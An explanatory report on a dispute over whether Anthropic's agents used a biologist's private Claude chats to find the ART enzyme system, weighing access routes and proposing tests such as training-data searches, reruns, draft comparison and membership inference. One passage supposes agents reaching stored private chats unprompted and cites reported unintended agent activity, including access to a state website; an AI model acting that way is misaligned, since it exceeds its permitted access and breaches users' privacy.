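To get Mestre's observation from training, Mythos 5 would have had to retain it from among trillions of other words. Reading it during the search would have been much simpler. An agent that opened a single draft about the repeats would have had the whole finding in its context and could have gone straight to the right phages. But the agent would have needed access to the draft in Mestre's own accounts, in Anthropic's stored copies of his chats or somewhere public. Without that access, someone who knew what the draft contained would have had to give the agent a hint.

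### How Claude reaches a user's files

When someone connects Claude to Google Drive, Google asks them to log in and approve the access. It then issues a token, a long string of characters that represents their permission. If Claude needs a file during one of Mestre's chats, Anthropic's software sends his token with the request, and Google returns the file only if his account is allowed to open it. The text then enters the context of that chat. Slack connections work much the same way.

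An agent working in another account does not have Mestre's token, even if it has a Google Drive connector of its own, as some of Anthropic's biology agents did. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a separate project in which Anthropic gave Claude internet access and connectors for Google Drive, Slack, Gmail and bioRxiv. A Drive connector opens the account that somebody logged into, and Anthropic's scientists presumably logged into their own, so an agent using their connector would not have gained access to Mestre's files just because he had connected Drive and Slack too. It could have read his draft only if he had shared it with one of those scientists, or if he had opened it to anyone with the link and the agent had the link. Nobody has reported either, or that the agents in the ART search had connectors at all.

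Claude's other ways of keeping a user's material are also tied to accounts. A file attached to a chat stays with that chat. A project is a group of chats that share reference files. On plans for organisations, members can share a project with colleagues, so Mestre's co-workers might have been able to see his files if they used such a plan, but Anthropic's biologists would not have been in the same organisation. Claude's memory feature draws only on the user's own earlier chats.

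### How the separation could have failed

The software that enforces this separation could have bugs. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats. A similar bug at Anthropic could have put another user's text into an agent's session. But that would explain the overlap only if the user, out of everyone who uses Claude, happened to be Mestre and the text was about the repeats. A random leak is therefore a very poor explanation.

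Somebody could instead have given the agents his material on purpose. Anthropic stores chats on its own systems, including any text Claude read through a connector, so an employee with access could have copied some into the agents' working folder or built a tool to search them. Claude Code can read files on the computer where it runs, so the agents could easily have read the copies. The employee would have needed a reason, and probably help from someone outside the biology team, because Anthropic says that team cannot see user transcripts.

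The agents might also have got into the stored chats without anyone intending it, though no one has reported any sign that they tried. This is more plausible than it would have been a few years ago. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, and had notified the government of New South Wales that the agents had accessed a state website. But the ART agents already had an enormous database of proteins to search, so they had little reason to break into private chats to look for enzymes.

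There is no evidence that any of these failures happened. The published account of the agent's session mentions no private file, which counts against them, but the account covers only part of the search. The coverage does not list which folders and internal services the agents could reach.

### Employees who can read chats

Under the rules Anthropic published in 2025, its employees could not read a user's chats by default. The two main exceptions were chats the user agreed to share, for example by sending feedback on them, and chats that designated safety staff needed to read to enforce the company's usage policy.

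The employees most likely to have seen Mestre's chats were therefore people looking for misuse. If a filter for dangerous biology had flagged one of his conversations about phages, a reviewer would have checked whether he was making something harmful, and could have closed the case without considering the repeats.

These rules make it easier to believe Anthropic's statement that its molecular biology team has no access to user transcripts, because enzyme research is not among the exceptions. But "no access" could mean either that the team can never obtain transcripts or only that its members would have to ask for permission.

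The phrase "molecular biology team" may not cover everyone who worked on ART, either. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein counts only four senior molecular biologists among the paper's six authors. If the other two belong to different teams, the statement does not literally apply to them. This probably matters little, because one part of the paper that is clearly not molecular biology, the analysis of Mythos 5's internal signals, must have come after an agent had noticed the repeats.

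A tip from an employee would most likely have entered through the initial prompt, and prompts vary widely in length. In the protein project, Anthropic also described human involvement as minimal beyond the initial prompt, but that prompt was roughly 30,000 tokens long, or about a quarter of a novel. A prompt that long could easily contain expert advice, including advice its writer got from someone else.

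The prompt for ART may have been much shorter. The one-line paraphrases in the press contain no hint about repeats, but they may leave out pages of background.

### What usage statistics could reveal

Anthropic's biologists could perhaps have learned from Mestre's chats without anyone reading them. AI companies study what people use their models for, and a company that noticed many biologists asking about RTs might decide to study RTs.

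In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool for this kind of analysis. A model first summarises each chat and is told to leave out details that could identify the user. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few users or conversations. Analysts can then see how common a subject is without opening the chats.

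Mestre's sessions might have ended up with many other scientists' sessions in a group titled something like "Edit manuscripts on microbial genomics". An analyst would learn that biologists use Claude to edit manuscripts, which would not help anyone find ART.

As with training data, removing personal details would do little to protect an unpublished idea. Grouping the chats protects it, because one laboratory's observation would be lost in the description of a broader subject unless its members had so many similar chats that they formed their own group. Clio's minimum numbers are meant to exclude small groups, but a team with several accounts might conceivably meet them. Even then, somebody would have had to choose to look at a very small part of the results.

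Usage statistics could more plausibly have influenced the choice to study RTs than the discovery of the repeats. But RTs were already a popular subject, and Anthropic had hired biologists who knew the field. If the statistics encouraged the choice, Mestre's chats would have been a tiny part of them, and the company would very probably have seen the same trend without him. No one has reported that the biology team used such statistics, and Anthropic's reply to Mestre did not address them. A denial of access to transcripts might not cover a summary of the topics in thousands of them.

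### Whether the agents searched the web

The agents had some way to look up earlier research, since the one that found ART searched the literature before submitting its report. 张 mentions this search but does not say what the agent searched. It could have been the open web, a database of papers or a folder of papers the scientists had supplied.

There is reason to suspect that the agents could search the web. Yoon and colleagues ran the search with Claude Code, which can normally search the web and open pages, although users can turn those tools off. In the protein project, Anthropic gave Claude internet access and a collection of papers, and told it to check that its designs were original. Checking whether anyone had already described ART would call for similar access. But the two projects used different software and models, so the protein project is only a rough guide to what access the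 agents had in the ART search.

Anthropic's scientists knew that a model might find answers online. For the protein project, they included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude could not rely on earlier successes in its training data or on the web. They could take this precaution because they chose the targets in advance. In an open-ended search for unknown enzymes, nobody could check beforehand whether the answer was already online.

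Web access would have helped an agent find jumbotrons only if something about them was public. A bioRxiv connector, for example, can find posted preprints but not a draft on somebody's computer. The agent also remarked on the repeats before its literature search, so if the idea came from the web, it would have had to come from an earlier session.

### Whether anything about jumbotrons was public

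Mestre's team had not published a paper, but unpublished research can still be partly public. Scientists present work in progress in talks and on posters, and conferences put the abstracts online. Computational biologists often keep their code in public repositories, where a file name or comment could reveal what a script searches for.

A web search for the nickname "jumbotrons" finds no mention of the system from before the dispute. This is only weak evidence that nothing was public, because laboratory nicknames often aren't used outside the laboratory, and an agent could have learned just as much from a poster about "repeats near phage reverse transcriptases" that didn't use the word. Conference abstracts, code repositories and thesis records could all contain such a description.

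The most obvious place to look for a public description of his work is his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. Doctoral defences in Denmark are open to the public, and universities usually announce them online, often with a summary. If Mestre defended before the agents' search and the announcement mentioned the repeats, an agent with web access could have found it. It is unclear whether he had defended by then. In mid-October, Sabah still described his findings as not publicly shared, which suggests that any public summary was vague or left jumbotrons out.

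A user can also make a chat public by creating a share link. In 2025 some Claude chats shared this way appeared in Google's search results. Mestre has not said that he shared any chats, and it would be odd to share unpublished research this way, but a colleague might have used a link to pass on some code without realising that others could find it.

If an agent did find a poster or an abstract, Mestre's work would have helped Claude find ART and he would have a strong claim to credit, but his private chats would have played no part. Anthropic would also have to explain why it knew of no earlier published work when its own agents had read some.

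The agent submitted ART as a new system after searching for earlier research, which is some evidence that the agents had not looked up Rodríguez Mestre's work. If a clear public description of jumbotrons had existed, a competent web search would have had a good chance of finding it, and the agent would have had every reason to mention it in the report. A search limited to published papers would have missed a poster or a thesis announcement, but then that agent could not have got the idea from one either.

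## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

An investigator would need material from both Mestre and Anthropic. Mestre has the dated drafts and chats, and Anthropic has the training data, the agents' logs and the model. At least five tests could use this material, and some would take very little effort.

### Putting the dates in order

Mestre could start by searching his chat history for the first message that mentions repeats beside the RT. He would note which account he used and whether it allowed training on his chats at the time, and his colleagues would do the same. Anthropic would supply the last date new data entered any stage of Mythos 5's training.

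If the first such message dates from March 2026 and the newest training data is from January, his chats cannot have taught Mythos 5 about the repeats. The same is true if every relevant chat was on an account opted out of training, provided that Anthropic followed its rules and none of the exceptions applied. If there are a dozen eligible chats from November 2025, training remains possible, which is roughly the current situation. The dates can rule out training as a route but cannot show that it happened. They are also little help in determining whether an employee passed on a hint.

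### Searching the training data

Anthropic could search all of Mythos 5's training data for strings that appear in Mestre's material and hardly anywhere else. "Jumbotron" alone would return many results about baseball, so Anthropic would have to search for it near a word like "phage". The team's private gene labels would work better, as would function names from its scripts or long runs of words from a draft.

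Mestre may not want to send a list of his unpublished results to the company he suspects, so he could send hashes instead. A hash function turns text into a short code that nobody can practically turn back into the text. Mestre could split his drafts into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and send Anthropic only the code for each run. Anthropic would process its training data in the same way and look for matching codes. This would miss paraphrases, because changing one word changes the code. Hashes of single labels would also be less private, since someone could guess a label, hash it and compare the codes.

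If Anthropic found a match, it would need to check where the document came from, because the phrase might also appear on a public poster or web page. A match in one of Mestre's stored chats would contradict the company's denial, at least as most people would read it. But it would not show that the chat helped the agents, since models retain little of most texts they see once.

A search that found nothing would be strong evidence in Anthropic's favour if it covered every stage of training, Claude's replies to Mestre, and any training examples written by other models. Many people would not trust Anthropic to run this search on itself, so it would be better for an outside auditor to do it under a confidentiality agreement.

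### Running the search again

It would be most useful to know how often agents find ART without help from Mestre. Anthropic could estimate this by repeating the search with an older Claude model whose training ended before his team told Claude about the repeats. It would keep the same brief and database, block web access because many articles about ART are now online, and count the runs that produce a report on the RT and its array. The test would need many runs because agents make different choices each time.

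The original search used 215.6 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, one run would cost about $2,200 and twenty runs about $43,000, which Anthropic could easily afford.

If the older model reported ART in 12 of the 20 runs, the overlap with Mestre's work would need no special explanation. No reports in 20 runs would be harder to interpret, since the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, and an older model might miss ART simply because it is worse at biology. Anthropic could check for weaker biology skills by counting how many of the other systems in the original reports the older model finds. If it finds most of those but never ART, something that specifically helps with ART probably changed between the two models. Candidates would include Mestre's chats and a newly published paper.

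A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with Rodríguez Mestre's chats and one without. Repeating all of Mythos 5's training for this would be extremely expensive, but Anthropic could use a small model or repeat only the later stages.

Outsiders could repeat the search with a rival company's model, which could not have learned from Mestre's chats with Claude unless the contents of those chats had got out some other way. They would need Anthropic's exact brief, its protein database, and a model that finished training before the announcement on 23 September. If the rival's agents often reported ART, that would be good evidence that Claude did not need Mestre's data. If they didn't, the reason might just be that the models differ in ability.

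None of these reruns could detect a very slight influence. Anthropic would need nearly four million runs of each model to reliably distinguish a 60% chance of reporting ART from a 60.1% chance.

### Comparing his drafts with Anthropic's report

Two groups that read the same public DNA will describe the same genes, so a comparison should focus on choices that the DNA doesn't determine, such as where each repeat unit begins. Each unit is about 200 letters long and the next one follows directly, so the starting point is partly a matter of convention. Two groups choosing at random would pick the same starting letter about one time in 200, but they might agree much more often if they used the same software or both started where the RNA starts.

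Other revealing matches would be a gene whose start both groups mark in the wrong place, a phage that both mislabel, or a private name that both use for the partner gene.

Mestre could make this comparison today without anyone's permission, because Anthropic's preprint is public. His own work is not, so, as Recul points out, no outsider can yet compare the two. A comparison by a neutral biologist with access to both would be more convincing, but the biologist would need proof that Mestre's drafts predate Anthropic's announcement. The best Anthropic document to use is the agent's original report, because the scientists directed the later analysis and may have changed names and boundaries.

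Even a shared mistake could have an innocent cause. Mestre's team and Anthropic's agents could have downloaded the same faulty entry from a public database. Both also used Claude to write code. If Claude models tend to write a repeat-finding script with the same odd setting, both groups could make the same mistake without any of Mestre's data reaching the agents. An investigator could test this by giving an older Claude the same task several times and checking whether it makes the mistake too.

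### How far the results would move an estimate

One can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, including the prior, the probability one would give the claim before seeing the evidence.

Imagine 10,000 disputes like this one, and say that the AI company's agents drew on the scientist's private work in 5% of them, or 500. When they did, they reported the same system 90% of the time, which makes 450 overlaps. In the other 9,500 disputes, the agents had only public knowledge. If agents like these would find the system 60% of the time anyway, there are another 5,700 overlaps. The agents drew on the scientist's work in 450 of the 6,150 disputes with an overlap:

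450 ÷ (450 + 5,700) ≈ 7%

So the overlap raises the estimate only from 5% to 7%. But if independent agents would find the system just 1% of the time, there are only 95 overlaps without any use of private work, and the result is very different:

450 ÷ (450 + 95) ≈ 83%

People who disagree about Mestre's case may therefore disagree mainly about how hard ART was to find, so rerunning the search would be very valuable.

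The next step starts with the 7% from the easy-to-find case and adds the comparison of drafts. Agents that drew on his work would not necessarily copy an arbitrary error from it, so the example uses a 20% chance that they would.

| Result of the comparison | Chance if the agents drew on his work | Chance if they did not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error with no known common cause | 20% | 0.1% | 94% |
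| Shared error that Claude often makes by itself | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| No shared error | 80% | 99.9% | 6% |

Finding a shared error with no other explanation would raise the estimate from 7% to 94%, far more than the overlap did. Finding no such error would barely change it.

### Asking the model what it remembers

An investigator could also ask Mythos 5, with its tools turned off, about details that appear only in Mestre's drafts. A fair test might use 40 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model that guessed would get about 10 right, and 18 or more only about once in 200 attempts.

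A model that knows phage biology may score above chance, so the investigator should put the same questions to an older Claude model and compare the scores. The wrong options should also be as plausible as the right ones. If Mythos 5 did much better than the older model on arbitrary details, such as private labels, the gap would be hard to explain without training on his drafts or something derived from them. A score near 10 would be weak evidence against such training, because models can retain a text without being able to answer questions about it.

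Mestre could run this test himself if he had access to Mythos 5. Newer models would be less suitable, because their training data may include articles about the dispute. His questions would reveal some unpublished details to Anthropic, so he would want an account whose conversations aren't used for training.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that models often process text they trained on slightly differently from other text. For example, *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) reports that they tend to predict the next word with higher confidence in text they trained on. But some text is easy to predict anyway, so a standard sentence from a methods section might score highly even if the model wasn't trained on the draft containing it.

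Researchers can correct for this by training "shadow models", which imitate the target model, some with the text in question and some without it. If the target's output looks more like that of the models trained on the text, the target probably trained on it too. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits Shokri and colleagues with introducing this approach. Training shadow models for a model like Mythos 5 would be very expensive, and outsiders don't know enough about how Anthropic trained it to imitate it well.

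*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports how reliably a dozen such methods worked on fine-tuned models. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the texts the model had not trained on, the methods caught only about 1% to 8% of the texts it had trained on. In one set of results, the best method caught 30%, but only when set to wrongly flag 10% of the unseen texts.

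At the stricter setting, the best result was 7.5% of the trained texts caught, with 1% of the others wrongly flagged. If an investigator thought there was a 5% chance that one of Mestre's drafts was in the training data, a positive test would raise that to about 28%, and a negative test would lower it to about 4.7%. A negative result from an outside test is weak evidence because the test misses more than nine in ten trained texts, so it would probably come back negative whether or not the draft was in the training data.

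Fine-tuning is also a relatively easy case. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* notes that each text leaves a weaker signal as models get larger and train on more data with fewer repetitions. Many methods also need the exact probability the model gives each word, which companies often don't show users.

Mestre may have dozens of drafts and long chats, which would help because newer methods combine the weak signals from many texts to test whether a whole collection was in the training data. He would need a comparison set that Claude could not have trained on, ideally drafts on the same subjects and from the same months that he had kept only on his own computer. If he used later drafts, the test might only detect changes in his writing or in the research.

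### What he can demand under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in Denmark the right to ask a company whether it is using their personal data. If it is, the company must provide a copy and explain why it uses the data, who receives the data and how long it expects to keep them. Mestre could ask Anthropic for his stored chats and attachments. He could also ask whether it trained any models on them and which ones, although the company might answer the last question only in general terms.

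The law defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court decided that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data, partly because they reflected what he knew and how he thought. A dissertation draft in Mestre's account would probably qualify for similar reasons. But the fact that a phage enzyme has repeats beside it is not information about Mestre. If a dataset contains that fact with nothing connecting it to him, the right of access probably doesn't cover it. The right also wouldn't entitle him to an account of everything that happened to his discovery.

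Access would be harder to get if Anthropic has separated chats from users' names. A company can generally refuse access if it can show that it cannot tell which records belong to the person asking, unless that person provides information that identifies the records. Mestre could therefore include distinctive sentences from his chats in his request. If Anthropic accepted them, it would have to do something close to the training-data search described above, though it might well argue that the matching text was not personal data.

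The right to a copy also has to be balanced against other people's rights, including trade secrets, so Mestre is unlikely to get the training set or the complete logs of the ART search this way. His colleagues would each have to request their own chats. Danish law has an exemption for personal data that an organisation uses only for scientific or statistical purposes, but a company that trains a commercial model would have difficulty relying on it.

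If he found the answer inadequate, he could complain to Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority. Anthropic serves its European users through an Irish company, so the Irish regulator would probably lead the case. Regulators can order a company to provide information and can audit how it uses personal data, so a complaint could be much more powerful than an access request, though it could take years.

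In a lawsuit over copyright or trade secrets, a court might order Anthropic to disclose relevant records, including ones that aren't personal data. Mestre would first need a plausible claim, and he has said he isn't alleging that Anthropic deliberately took his work.

### Requests and inquiries so far

The public dispute has consisted mainly of interviews and short statements. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reviews the coverage up to 3 October. It describes Mestre's suspicion and Anthropic's denial, but no access request, regulatory complaint, independent audit or university inquiry into his data. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* attributes only one practical step to Mestre, his decision to stop using Claude.

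Some of this could be happening privately, because neither the user nor the company has to announce an access request. The University of Copenhagen could also have its own reasons to investigate, because the Google Drive that Mestre connected to Claude held his whole team's projects.
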